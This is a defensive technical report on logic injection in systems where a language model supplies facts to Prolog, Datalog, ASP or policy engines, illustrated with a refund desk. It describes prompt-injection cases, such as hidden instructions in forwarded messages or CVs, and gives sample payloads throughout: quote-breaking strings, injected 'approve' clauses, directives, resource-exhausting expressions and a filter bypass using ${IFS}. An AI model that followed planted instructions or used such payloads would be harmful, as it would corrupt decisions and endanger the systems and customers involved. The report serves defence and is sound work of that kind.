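# Guarding logic-based rule engines against injection from model-generated text

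## Language models that supply facts to a rule engine

A rule engine is a program that derives conclusions from stated facts by fixed logical rules. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built the first version of Prolog, still the best-known language for writing such rules, in Marseille in 1972. For most of the time since, people and databases supplied the facts. In many newer systems, a large language model reads an email, a datasheet or a web page and turns it into facts, and the engine applies its rules to them to reach a decision. This lets the engine use information from ordinary text, which it cannot process by itself. It is also risky, because the model can misread the text, and whoever wrote the text may have worded it to get a particular decision.

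### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program consists of facts and rules. A fact asserts that a predicate holds for some arguments. For example, `reason(c17, damaged)` means that the reason for claim c17 is damage. The predicate `reason` names a relation, while `c17` and `damaged` are symbols, constants that the engine treats as indivisible names. The engine can only check whether two symbols are the same, not what they mean. (Prolog manuals call a symbol an atom, but this report avoids that word because logicians use it for a predicate together with its arguments.) A word that begins with a capital letter or an underscore is a variable, which can stand for any value.

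A rule states what follows from what. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) has a compact example:

```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so for any X and Y, `p(X,Y)` holds if `q(Y,X)` and `s(X)` hold. In first-order logic, this is ∀x∀y((q(y,x) ∧ s(x)) → p(x,y)).

A query is a statement that someone puts to the engine to see whether it follows. If the query is ground (contains no variables), the answer is yes or no. Otherwise, the engine returns the values that make it true. Prolog works backwards from the query. It looks for a fact or a rule whose left-hand side matches, turns that rule's conditions into new queries, and continues until it reaches facts or has no more facts or rules to try.

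Many rules also need to express that something is not the case. Logic programs usually do this with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the engine cannot derive it. People read a railway timetable the same way, assuming there is no train at 3:10 if none is listed. This works as long as the timetable is complete. Negation as failure is weaker than logical negation because it relies only on the absence of a proof. *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions* accordingly notes that Prolog's "no" conveys less information than its "yes", which rests on a proof.

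The main families of language share these ideas and differ in how much else they allow. Prolog is a full programming language, and *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) lists among its defining features the ability to handle pieces of a program as data and to run data as a goal. Datalog is a subset of Prolog in which arguments cannot have internal structure. Answer set programming (ASP) is for hard search problems. The program describes the conditions a solution must satisfy, and a solver computes the sets of statements that satisfy them, known as stable models or answer sets. Policy languages are limited to decisions such as whether a user may open a file. Rego is a policy language that Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes as inspired by Datalog and extended to structured documents such as JSON. Cedar, presented in *Cedar* (2024), is another.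 It denies any request that no policy permits, lets a prohibition override every permission, and always returns the same decision for the same request, data and policies.

### A refund desk

Suppose a shop lets a model read customers' emails about refunds. For each claim the model fills three fields: `reason`, which is one of `damaged`, `late`, `wrong_item` and `other`; `amount`, an integer from 0 to 1000; and `suspicious`, which is true or false. The shop's policy is a single rule:

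```
approve(C) :- reason(C, damaged), amount(C, A), 200 >= A, not suspicious(C).
```

The rule approves claim C if its reason is damage, its amount A is no more than 200, and nothing shows that C is suspicious.

Claim c17 comes from a customer whose teapot, price 120, arrived with a broken spout. The model returns `damaged`, 120 and false. Ordinary code turns these into two facts, `reason(c17, damaged)` and `amount(c17, 120)`. It adds no third fact, because false simply means that `suspicious(c17)` stays out of the program. The shop's software then queries `approve(c17)`:

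1. The query matches the left-hand side of the rule with C = c17, which leaves four conditions to establish.
2. `reason(c17, damaged)` is among the facts.
3. `amount(c17, A)` matches `amount(c17, 120)`, so A = 120.
4. 200 >= 120 is true.
5. The engine looks for a way to derive `suspicious(c17)`, finds neither a fact nor a rule, and so `not suspicious(c17)` succeeds.

All four conditions hold and the engine approves the claim.

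If the teapot costs 450 instead, the reason still matches and A becomes 450, but 200 >= 450 is false. The engine goes back to look for another amount for c17, then for another rule that could yield `approve(c17)`, and finds neither. The query fails, and the shop treats the failure as a refusal. The program doesn't define a refusal, and the shop would get the same "no" if the amount had never reached the engine.

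Missing facts are a hazard because, although leaving out the `reason` fact blocks an approval, leaving out the `suspicious` fact permits one. It also follows that adding a fact can remove a conclusion. For example, adding `suspicious(c17)` to the first program removes the approval.

### Why people divide the work

A model could read the email and the refund policy and decide the claim itself. People who give the decision to a rule engine instead mostly want it to be repeatable and auditable. Bogliolo (2026), in *Euclid-MCP*, stresses that the engine returns a proof tree, which records the rules and facts that led to the conclusion. For the teapot, the proof tree is the five steps above, which a clerk can check in a minute. The shop can also change its limit from 200 to 250 by editing one number and know exactly which claims the change affects.

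Accuracy is another argument, though the evidence for it is thinner. Bogliolo reports testing two models on five questions about 1,053 facts on users and permissions. Without an engine, each model answered only two questions correctly, while the smaller one answered all five with Prolog. But neither was a frontier model in 2026, and the prompts for the models without an engine averaged about 400 tokens, which is too short to contain the facts.

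In *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models*, Alviano, Grillo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of work, in which the model extracts candidate facts from text and answer set programming (ASP) handles the reasoning and consistency checks. They formalize the model as a function that takes a text and a predicate and returns a set of ground facts. They assume nothing about the model's reliability, so this set may be incomplete or contain spurious facts.

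A sound rule engine derives only what follows from its premises, so a false premise can lead it to a false conclusion. If a customer emails to complain about a late delivery and the model returns `damaged`, the engine will approve the claim and produce a valid proof. An auditor would find `reason(c17, damaged)` in the proof but would have to open the email to discover that it is false.

### Where bad facts come from

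A false fact can enter the program because the model makes an error, the user lies, or someone else has planted an instruction in the text.

Language models can supply wrong facts even when no one is attacking them. One of the test texts in Alviano and colleagues describes a graph with three layers of three nodes each but names only two nodes, n7 and n9, in the last layer. A model could easily add n8, which the text never places there. Without logical checks on the output, Llama 3.1 8B extracted a perfect set of facts from 32% of the graph descriptions, and GPT-OSS 120B from 67%. On texts about four kinds of logic puzzle, no model extracted a perfect set in this baseline, partly because it requested the predicates of all four puzzles for every text. Adding logical conditions on which facts were admissible raised GPT-OSS to 100% on the graphs but only to about 56% on the puzzles. Stronger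 models presumably make fewer such errors, but a desk that handles thousands of emails will still encounter some.

A dishonest user is a different problem, because the model can read the user's text correctly and still supply a false fact. If a customer writes that an intact teapot arrived broken, `damaged` is a faithful reading of the email, so improving the model's reading doesn't help.

The remaining source is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of doing its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The attack is indirect when, as here, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later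 process. A refund desk is exposed in the same way because customers forward courier reports and sellers' messages. A seller who pays for refunds could hide a line in such a message telling any AI system to record the reason as `other`, and the honest customer would then lose a valid claim. Customers can also inject instructions themselves, and the `suspicious` field offers less protection than it seems to, because the same model fills it in after reading the same text.

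Measured success rates differ widely. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions, some of them aimed at customer-support agents. When they tested webpage injections on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against AI agents, reports an average success rate of 19.6%. Its results give little reason to expect that newer models alone will solve the problem, since attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

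The experiment closest to a refund desk produced the highest figures. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety sheets and vendor offers, into structured records. Instructions hidden in the documents succeeded 57.0% of the time. The documents were synthetic, and three of the five models were open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which pushes the average up. Against the most resistant model, a Claude Sonnet, instructions to abandon the task never worked, but instructions to replace a true value with a false one worked in 45% of trials. A request to correct a value looks like ordinary business, and an attacker at the refund desk needs to change only one value. Nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web try to override the task instead, which may partly explain their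 low success rate.

### How much the model may write

Systems that pair a language model with a rule engine differ in how much of the program they let the model write. Some let it fill in values, some let it assert facts, and some let it write rules or queries.

At the refund desk, the model only fills in values. The shop's code chooses the predicates and attaches the claim number from the shop's own records. If that code enforces the permitted values, the model can return only 4 × 1001 × 2 = 8,008 different records. Some will be false for a given email, but the shop can list them all in advance and check what its rule does with each one.

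A model that asserts facts also chooses which predicates to use and how many facts to state. *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, by Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues, describes a shopping assistant of this kind. When a user asks for blue cashmere coats under €1500, the model expresses the request as ground Datalog facts such as `filter_by("price", "lte", 1500)`. The model can never operate the page directly, and a deterministic check runs before any action.

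The extra freedom is large. With the refund desk's three predicates and a single claim, there are 4 + 1001 + 1 = 1,006 possible ground facts. The model could assert any subset of them, so there are 2^1006 possible outputs, a 303-digit number. Many of these are incoherent, with two reasons or several amounts for one claim, but the engine does not reject them. Given both `amount(c17, 150)` and `amount(c17, 900)`, it approves the claim because it needs only one value of A within the limit.

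Letting a model write rules or queries gives it partial control over the policy. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) prompts a model to turn a website's text into a complete Prolog knowledge base, including the conditions under which someone has a right or an obligation. The user then supplies only yes/no facts, such as whether they are a minor. Euclid-MCP also lets the model write facts, rules and queries, though in a restricted language. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a more guarded design for exploring legal-style arguments, in which the model translates a plain-English request into a candidate fact, assumption or rule. Its developers admit a model only after it has passed every case of a test suite in every repetition. If the refund desk's model could write rules, it could approve the claim with the single line `approve(c17).`, regardless of the limit or the reason.

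### The trust boundary

A trust boundary is the line in a system where incoming data must be checked before it is accepted. In all these designs, it runs between the model and the engine. The shop controls the rule, the limit of 200, the claim number and the code that builds the facts. The email, its attachments and everything the model writes after reading them are on the untrusted side.

The model counts as an untrusted source even though the shop chose it and wrote its instructions. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the web-security foundation OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach backend functions. OWASP reasons that whoever influences the prompt can influence the output, so passing that output on unchecked gives the user indirect access to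 those functions. OWASP's examples are database queries and system commands, but the same risk applies to a Prolog engine that accepts model text as program text.

A model cannot enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C points out that it does not separate the two in its prompt and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases, by guaranteeing that the database never interprets an input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent remedy, and recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

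Passing a value from the model to the rule engine resembles a database query, and careful code can ensure that `damaged` arrives as a symbol and never as code to be run. There is no such protection when the model reads the email. Code at the boundary can check that the value is one of the four permitted reasons, but establishing that the teapot was broken takes other evidence.

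## How model text can alter a logic program

A program can give a fact to a rule engine by passing the values through a function call, so that the engine receives a finished symbol or number. It can also write the fact out as source text, which the engine then parses along with the rules. Source text opens the engine to logic injection, in which the engine reads input meant as a value as a variable, a clause, a goal or a command. (A clause is a fact or a rule. A goal is a condition the engine sets out to prove.)

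Suppose the refund desk's Python code pastes the model's answers straight into the program and never checks them against the four permitted reasons:

```
facts = f"reason(c17, {reason}). amount(c17, {amount})."
janus.consult("desk", facts + policy)
```

The Janus library connects Python to SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system, and `consult` loads program text. If the model returns `damaged` and 120, the engine gets the two correct facts. The developer intends `{reason}` to hold one word, but the parser receives a single string that doesn't mark which characters came from the model.

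SWI-Prolog's documentation for Janus strongly advises against building queries this way, partly because of injection attacks and partly because it is slower. It recommends a fixed query string and a separate dictionary of input values:

```
janus.query_once("assertz(reason(c17, R))", {"R": reason})
```

Here `assertz` adds a fact, and Janus converts the value of R directly, without parsing it as Prolog, so the model's output becomes a single symbol, whatever characters it contains.

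Developers can also parse model text by accident, since Prolog systems offer similar-looking predicates that treat text differently. ECLiPSe's *term_string(?Term, ?String)* parses a string as a Prolog term, which can be any symbol, number, variable or structure built from them. ECLiPSe's *atom_string(?Atom, ?String)* makes a symbol from the characters as they stand, so "Tom" remains a name. Hofmann (2017), in *term_string/2 results in a syntax error if the string starts with '?'*, ran into this difference in SWI-Prolog, where the text `?x` caused a syntax error in one predicate and became an ordinary symbol in the other. SWI-Prolog's *Analysing and Constructing Atoms* describes an older predicate, `atom_to_term`, that also returns a list of the variables it found in the text, which is useful in a programming tool but a warning sign in a refund desk.

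### What counts as injection

The formal accounts of injection come from work on web databases. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann model a web application as a function that joins fixed strings and user inputs into a query. In one example, a shop page looks up a customer's stored card numbers. The code doubles every quotation mark in the input, so a user can't end a quoted string early. But the card type is a number with no quotes around it, so the input `2 OR 1=1` makes the database return every card it holds.

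Their definition uses the parse tree, which shows how a grammar groups the characters of a query. When the input is `2`, one node of the tree covers the input exactly. When it is `2 OR 1=1`, no node does, because the 2 belongs to the comparison `cardtype=2` and the rest belongs to other parts of the condition. A query counts as an attack if it parses and at least one input in it is not the complete text under a node of a kind the programmer permits. A query that doesn't parse doesn't count as an attack, since the database would not run it.

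The same thing happens in Prolog if the desk checks its limit by pasting the amount into the query `200 >= {amount}`. The text `450 ; true` produces

```
200 >= 450 ; true
```

and since the semicolon means "or", the query succeeds for any amount.

Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a tool called SQLCHECK. It marks where each input begins and ends, then parses the query with a grammar that allows the marks only around permitted nodes. They proved that it blocks exactly the attacks their definition covers. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two languages. In each language, it stopped all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. The attacks came from published reports of vulnerabilities, and nobody had designed them to beat SQLCHECK. A Prolog version would need extra care because Prolog programs can change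 the grammar by defining new operators.

*Defining Code-injection Attacks* (Ray and Ligatti, 2012) argues that a change in structure is the wrong test for injection. If an attacker enters `exit()` where a query expects a PIN, the input passes the test because it fills a single node of the parse tree, a function call, yet the database runs the function. Some harmless inputs also fail the test. For example, an application might join a file name and an extension into one quoted string, so that neither input fills a node alone. Under Su and Wassermann's approach, a programmer could forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that an engineer would know every kind of node to forbid. They add that the same kind of node can be safe in one position and unsafe in another.

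They ask instead whether the input ends up inside a closed value, one that is fully evaluated and contains no free variables. Any injected character outside such a value is code. A free variable counts as code because the engine will later substitute something for it. In their SQL examples, entering `password` without quotes in a password check makes the query compare the password column with itself.

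Ray and Ligatti's definition is more useful for a rule engine than Su and Wassermann's. The symbol `damaged` and the variable `Damaged` each fill one node, so a check that allows any term will accept both. Su and Wassermann's method can separate them only if someone remembers to permit symbols and exclude variables, whereas Ray and Ligatti's definition separates them without that step.

Ray and Ligatti also prove that a well-chosen template alone can't make pasting safe. In their simplified version of SQL, any application that always copies some untrusted input into its query without inspecting it is open to code injection, provided that some non-empty input yields a valid query. The proof constructs an attack for each kind of value. They tailor it to SQL but describe the technique as general. In the refund desk example, a single capital letter in the pasted text is enough to inject code.

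A language model makes it harder to say what has been injected. Ray and Ligatti's main definition tracks characters that a program copies unchanged from an untrusted input. A model generates its output, so if only the email counts as untrusted, an instruction in the email could dictate the whole program without any character counting as copied. They also offer a broader definition that tracks every dependence on the input's data. A simpler approach is to treat the model itself as the untrusted source, as OWASP advises, which makes every character it writes suspect.

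Ray and Ligatti's strictest notion, code interference, covers any influence of untrusted input on the resulting program's code, even a choice between pieces that the programmer wrote. The original refund desk shows code interference because the model's true or false answer decides whether the clause `suspicious(c17)` enters the program. Ray and Ligatti accept that many reasonable applications behave this way. The shop wrote both versions of the program, so the remaining danger is that the model's answer selects the wrong one.

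### Capital letters and quotation marks

Logic injection doesn't require an attacker. Suppose a customer complains of a late parcel, and the model reads the email correctly but begins its answer with a capital letter:

```
intended   reason(c17, late).
received   Late
parsed     reason(c17, Late).
```

`Late` is now a variable, and a fact with a variable in it holds for every value. Claim c17 therefore has every reason at once, including `damaged`. If the amount is within the limit and nothing marks the claim as suspicious, the desk approves a refund for damage that no one reported. An answer that begins with an underscore causes the same problem, which is called variable capture. Prolog systems usually log a warning when a variable occurs only once, but this doesn't stop the refund.

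Variable capture can also affect queries. If the shop pastes `Damaged` into a query to check whether c17 has that reason, the query `reason(c17, Damaged)` succeeds if c17 has any reason on file.

An obvious repair is to put quotation marks in the template, so that the code writes `reason(c17, '{reason}').` The answer `Late` then becomes the symbol `'Late'`, which differs from `late` and matches nothing in the shop's rule. But the input can contain a quotation mark of its own:

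```
intended   reason(c17, 'other').
received   other'). reason(c17, 'damaged
parsed     reason(c17, 'other'). reason(c17, 'damaged').
```

The first quotation mark in the received text ends the symbol early, and the template's closing quotation mark completes the second fact. The claim now has two reasons, and the rule needs only one of them to be `damaged`.

Ordinary text can break the same template. If the desk also stored customers' names, the apostrophe in O'Brian would leave a symbol unclosed, and the engine couldn't read the clause. According to SWI-Prolog's documentation, `consult` prints any errors it finds in the loaded text, and Python cannot easily capture them. The desk might then carry on without a fact that would have blocked an approval. Escaping rewrites such characters so that they stay inside the symbol, which can prevent this problem if the code follows the engine's rules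 exactly.

dmchurch, in *Language_server feedback*, a discussion on the SWI-Prolog forum, gives a similar example for a query interface, with a player's name that closes its quotation marks and adds a command to abort. The post proposes binding the name to a variable outside the query text. It then goes further and suggests that the interface should accept no Prolog text at all, only the name of a predicate and its arguments encoded as JSON.

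Scryer Prolog, a newer system written in Rust, faced the same problem while its developers were making it usable from other programming languages. They discussed how a user who pastes text into a query string could unknowingly allow remote code execution. In January 2025 the contributor bakaq was working on a way to build queries from terms instead of strings, and another contributor welcomed anything that would help prevent string injection.

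### Extra clauses

An attacker who can end one clause can begin another. With the original template, which has no quotation marks, it takes very little:

```
intended   reason(c17, other).
received   other). approve(c17
parsed     reason(c17, other). approve(c17).
```

The engine now has `approve(c17)` as a fact. The developer meant the model to fill in only one field, but the result is the same as if the shop had let the model write rules.

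An auditor would notice an added `approve(c17)`, because the engine's proof would consist of that single fact. Adding `reason(c17, damaged)` instead produces a proof that looks like any other. A seller could add `suspicious(c17)` to block an honest claim. The attacker can also use predicate injection, which means adding facts for predicates that the model was never supposed to use. For example, if the shop had another rule that approved every claim from its own staff, adding `staff(c17)` would be enough to get the claim approved. Predicate injection can therefore trigger rules that the developer never connected with the email.

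An extra clause can affect more claims if it contains a variable. The text `other). approve(C` adds a fact that approves every claim, including other customers' claims if the shop processes them in the same program.

### Directives and goals

In Prolog an extra clause can also run a command. A clause that starts with `:-` has no left-hand side and is called a directive. Prolog runs it while loading the program, before anyone asks a query:

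```
intended   reason(c17, other).
received   other). :- writeln(hello). seen(c17
parsed     reason(c17, other). :- writeln(hello). seen(c17).
```

This goal prints a word, but the same position could hold any goal that the Prolog process has permission to run, including goals that read files or start other programs. The documentation for SWI-Prolog's *sandbox.pl*, a library that checks goals before running them, warns that it is easy to write Prolog programs that can harm a computer.

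If the shop pastes text into queries, an attacker can add a goal without using a directive. With the query template `reason(c17, {reason})`, the text `damaged), writeln(hello` adds a second goal after the first. SWI-Prolog's *mqi* documents another interface for calling Prolog from Python, and says that query text sent through that interface should execute as it would at Prolog's interactive prompt.

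A term can also be stored in the program as data and become a goal later. The fact `reason(c17, writeln(hello))` does nothing by itself, because `writeln(hello)` is only an argument. But if the shop has a rule that passes the reason to `call`, which runs a term as a goal, Prolog will execute it. Ray and Ligatti similarly treat an injected function value as harmless until some other code applies it. SICStus Prolog's *Finding Multiple Solutions of a Call* describes reading a term from a string and using it with `call` as a simple way to run arbitrary Prolog code. To tell whether a field is safe, a developer therefore has to look at what the rules do with it.

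Hammar (2021), in *An RCE Exploit of a Remote SLD Resolver in Prolog*, showed that uploaded Prolog clauses can allow remote code execution (RCE), which means running one's own commands on someone else's computer. Hammar set up a Sudoku-solving server with Pengines, a SWI-Prolog library that lets clients send queries and upload clauses over the web. An honest client uploaded a puzzle as a fact and then asked for the solution. Hammar uploaded the same puzzle as a rule, with a condition that started a program on the server. The server had to run the condition to prove that the puzzle existed, and this let Hammar execute any command there.

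The server needed only a fact, and its own ordinary query triggered the attack. A refund desk that loaded model text as clauses would work the same way. Hammar's server ran without the sandbox that would have blocked the dangerous predicates. Early versions of Pengines left the sandbox off by default, but by 2021 it was on by default, so a server was exposed only if its operator disabled it. The attack was a demonstration on Hammar's own test server and involved no language model.

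People who connect models to Prolog expect injection attacks. For example, swipl-mcp-server, which gives AI applications access to SWI-Prolog, rejects dangerous directives when it loads a file and blocks a list of dangerous predicates. Its *Security Policy* still warns that "no security system is perfect".

### Wrong number or type of arguments

Prolog identifies a predicate by its name and its number of arguments. If the model answers `damaged, teapot`, the desk's template produces this:

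```
intended   reason(c17, damaged).
received   damaged, teapot
parsed     reason(c17, damaged, teapot).
```

The engine treats this three-argument fact as unrelated to the two-argument `reason` in the shop's rule. No fact matches that part of the rule, so the claim fails even though the model interpreted the email correctly.

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose the model writes whole facts and returns `suspicious(c17, high)`. The shop's rule looks for `suspicious` with one argument. If the shop has declared that this predicate may have no facts, the rule finds no match and approves the claim. Without that declaration, SWI-Prolog normally raises an error for an unknown procedure, which at least alerts the shop to the problem.

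A value of the wrong type can also make a rule fail silently or raise an error. In SWI-Prolog the string `"damaged"` is not the symbol `damaged`, so the rule fails if the value is pasted in with double quotation marks. If the amount arrives as the symbol `'120'`, comparing it with 200 raises an error. If the model writes `N/A` for an amount it couldn't find, Prolog reads it as one variable divided by another, and the comparison raises an error because neither variable has a value.

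Prolog loads the text `450-300` in the amount field as a structure containing two numbers and a minus sign. It does not evaluate the structure until it checks the condition `200 >= A`, which succeeds because the result is 150. A model could plausibly write `450-300` when given an email that mentions a price of 450 and an earlier refund of 300.

Ray and Ligatti don't count a plain type error as code injection, since the wrong value can still be a closed value. Their example is a query that compares a password with `TRUE`. The extra comma in `damaged, teapot` does count as injection, because it changes the fact around the value. Either mistake can remove a fact that a rule depends on, so the distinction matters less than the result to someone running the desk.

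### Input that exhausts the engine

Some inputs don't change the decision but prevent the engine from reaching one. If a Prolog system supports integers of any size, five characters in the amount field are enough to cause trouble:

```
intended   amount(c17, 120).
received   9^9^9
parsed     amount(c17, 9^9^9).
```

The expression means 9 raised to the power 9⁹. To compare it with 200, the engine has to compute a number with 369,693,100 digits, unless it hits a memory limit first.

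An extra clause can also create a loop. The text `other). reason(C, R) :- reason(C, R` adds a rule that a claim has a reason if it has that reason. The rule implies nothing new, but when standard Prolog uses it to try to prove `reason(c17, damaged)`, it gets the same goal again and never stops.

Stopping such a query from outside can be difficult. SWI-Prolog's documentation gives the example `repeat,fail`, which loops forever because `fail` keeps sending the engine back to `repeat`, which can succeed any number of times. When Prolog runs inside Python with the default settings, an interrupt doesn't stop this query, because Python handles interrupts only while executing its own code. The developer can turn on a periodic "heartbeat" that gives Python a chance to handle the interrupt.

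Queries built as strings can use up memory even when each query is harmless. Janus compiles each distinct query string and caches the result, on the assumption that a program uses a limited number of them. In *Memory problem while using the Janus library to call Prolog from Python*, Andrew found that memory use grew linearly over more than 100,000 queries, to almost a gigabyte in long-running instances, though a separate bug, since fixed, made the total much worse. A desk that pastes claim numbers into its queries creates a new string for every customer, whereas passing the numbers in an input dictionary would let it reuse the same string.

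Answer set programming usually uses the most computing resources during grounding, when the solver replaces variables with constants before it looks for solutions. An attacker could write a one-line rule with four independent variables, each ranging over 1,000 claims, which would have 1,000⁴ ground instances, or a trillion.

### Which engines are exposed

Prolog is vulnerable to every class of attack described here, because its programs can run commands and its facts can contain variables. Other languages prevent some of these attacks.

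Datalog normally requires every variable on the left-hand side of a rule to appear in a positive condition on the right. The fact `reason(c17, Late)` has no right-hand side where `Late` could appear, so the engine rejects it. ASP solvers have a similar requirement. A variable captured in a fact therefore causes an error instead of an approval, but one captured in a query or rule body can still match more than the developer intended. Pure Datalog always terminates, even on the circular rule about reasons, because a finite set of constants can produce only finitely many facts. Practical Datalog systems often add arithmetic, which can generate new numbers forever, and ASP solvers can have the same problem during grounding.

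Some answer set programming (ASP) and Datalog systems can also run commands. The ASP solver clingo can run Python or Lua scripts embedded in a program if it was built with support for them. Soufflé, a Datalog system, can call external C++ functions, and its programs can contain directives for reading and writing files. Text pasted into the program source could use these features, but a value supplied as data could not.

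Datalog systems often load facts from tables, which avoids the program parser, but the model's text can still break the table's format. If each line of a file is a fact and tabs separate the arguments, a tab in the text changes the number of arguments and a line break starts another fact. JSON built by joining strings has a similar weakness. A quotation mark in the text can end the value of `reason`, which lets the text after it add a second `reason` field, and many JSON parsers keep the last one. Using a library to write the format prevents both problems.

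Policy engines usually receive each request as structured data, separate from the policy, so model text can become a rule only if a developer pastes it into the policy source. Rego has a built-in function, `http.send`, for making network requests, so an injected rule could use the policy server to contact machines that the attacker can't reach directly. Because of the same danger, sandboxed code in SWI-Prolog may not call remote Pengines by default. According to *pengines_sandbox.pl*, this restriction keeps an application from becoming a proxy into a protected network.

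Cedar has no built-in functions for network or file access and no loops. Text pasted into a Cedar policy could still add a permission for everyone, but it couldn't override an existing prohibition. It could also add a prohibition that denies every request.

### How the text reaches the engine

An attacker at the refund desk usually has to get the payload through the model. For a field such as `reason`, which calls for a one-word classification, that probably takes prompt injection, with the email causing the model to return `other). approve(c17` instead of a normal answer. For names, addresses and quoted descriptions, the model is supposed to copy text from the email, so a customer can put the payload in the name itself and a model that copies it correctly will pass it on.

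The closest parallel is prompt-to-SQL injection, in which an attacker uses a prompt to make a model produce a harmful database query. For example, an application might let customers ask about their orders in English. The model translates each question into SQL, and the application runs it. An attacker can ask for other customers' orders, or hide that request in a product review that the model reads while answering someone else.

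Parameterised queries, the remedy for ordinary SQL injection, can't protect an application whose model writes the whole statement, because they need a fixed statement with slots for values. The same distinction applies to rule engines. A system that takes only values from its model can bind them as data and avoid having to parse them, while a system that takes rules or queries is accepting code and must limit what that code can do.

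A database administrator can give an application an account that can only read certain tables. A Prolog engine embedded in a Python process, however, normally has the same permissions as the process, and so does any injected goal.

The table shows where each kind of logic injection can occur and the earliest stage that reliably stops it. It assumes that the developer wants the model to supply values, not rules.

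| Class | Text received | Engines open to it | Stage that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark that ends a symbol early | `other'). reason(c17, 'damaged` | Any engine that parses pasted text | Passing the value as data |
| Variable capture | `Late` | Prolog in facts; most engines in queries | Converting text to a symbol without parsing it |
| Extra clause or predicate | `other). approve(c17` | Any engine that parses pasted text as program source | Passing the value as data |
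| Directive or goal | `other). :- writeln(hello). seen(c17` | Prolog; other engines with scripts, external functions or network access | Passing the value as data, and never passing it to `call` |
| Wrong number or type of arguments | `damaged, teapot` | All, though some report an error | Typed parsing, with the predicate fixed by the shop's code |
| Exhaustion by a single value | `9^9^9` | Engines that evaluate large arithmetic expressions | Typed parsing with a permitted range |
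| Exhaustion by an added rule | `other). reason(C, R) :- reason(C, R` | Prolog; a costlier rule can overload ASP and Datalog | Passing the value as data, with time and memory limits as a backstop |

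## Cleaning text into permitted symbols

The refund desk needs one of four symbols for the reason, but the model returns a string, which might be `damaged`, `Damaged.`, a whole sentence or an attack. Sanitisation rewrites or rejects the string so that only permitted symbols remain.

Some systems leave this step to the model. The prompt in *PrologMCP* (2026), which gives AI agents access to SWI-Prolog, tells the model to write symbols in lowercase with underscores for spaces. This instruction probably makes correct output more common, but the code that receives the output can't rely on it. Bogliolo removes one source of error by having the model mark variables with a dollar sign, so a capital letter no longer creates a variable.

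Developers can clean the text in ordinary code by deleting dangerous characters, escaping them, accepting only strings on a fixed list, or passing the string to the engine as a finished value. These methods are listed from weakest to strongest against injection. A finished value can still be the wrong symbol, so careful developers also check it against the list.

### Deleting characters

The simplest filter drops every character on a deny-list, such as quotation marks, brackets and full stops. It guarantees only that those characters are absent from the result. The text `Late` contains none of them, so it passes unchanged and becomes a variable if the code pastes it into a program.

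A filter that deletes a sequence of several characters can create the sequence it is meant to remove. If it deletes `:-` in a single pass, `::--` loses its middle two characters and the outer two form a new `:-`.

Attackers can also find substitutes for characters that a filter removes. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes a February 2026 attack on the public code of Datadog, a software-monitoring company. An automated agent called hackerbot-claw hid a shell command in a file name, and Datadog's workflow ran it. Instead of spaces, the command used `${IFS}`, a shell variable that usually contains a space, so a filter that deleted spaces would have left the command intact.

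A stricter filter keeps only letters and digits and converts the letters to lowercase. This removes nearly all of Prolog's syntax, but it also changes meanings. For example, `re-sent` becomes `resent`, so a parcel the shop sent again and a customer's resentment get the same symbol. In the amount field, `9.50` becomes `950`. Order numbers `1-12` and `11-2` both become `112`, so a fact about one order also applies to the other. The engine receives only the filtered text, so it can't detect the collision.

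### Escaping

To escape text for a Prolog symbol in single quotation marks, the code does the following:

1. Replace each backslash with two backslashes.
2. Replace each single quotation mark with `\'`.
3. Replace line breaks and other control characters with their escape codes.
4. Put single quotation marks around the result.

The name O'Brian becomes `'O\'Brian'`, which the parser turns back into the original name.

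A common shortcut is to double the quotation marks and do nothing else. This fails because, as the manual for SICStus Prolog explains, a backslash inside a quoted symbol starts an escape sequence. Suppose the shop stores a reason and a note this way:

```
reason    other\
note      ). approve(c17). %
parsed    reason(c17, 'other\'). note(c17, '). approve(c17). %').
```

Doubling quotation marks has no effect here because neither input contains one. The backslash makes the parser treat the first closing quotation mark as text, so the symbol continues until the mark that should have opened the note. The parser then reads the note as program text that approves the claim, and the `%` makes it ignore the rest of the line.

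The order of the steps matters too. If the code escaped quotation marks before doubling backslashes, a quotation mark would become `\\'`, which the parser would read as a backslash followed by the end of the symbol.

Correct escaping must satisfy the round-trip property:

parse(print(*t*)) = *t* for every term *t*.

Printing a term and parsing the resulting text must return the same term. An input that ended a symbol early or added a clause would violate this, because the parser would return something different from what the developer built. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe, 2015) points out that earlier definitions assumed the data inside the term was already valid, and requires the property to hold for malicious data as well.

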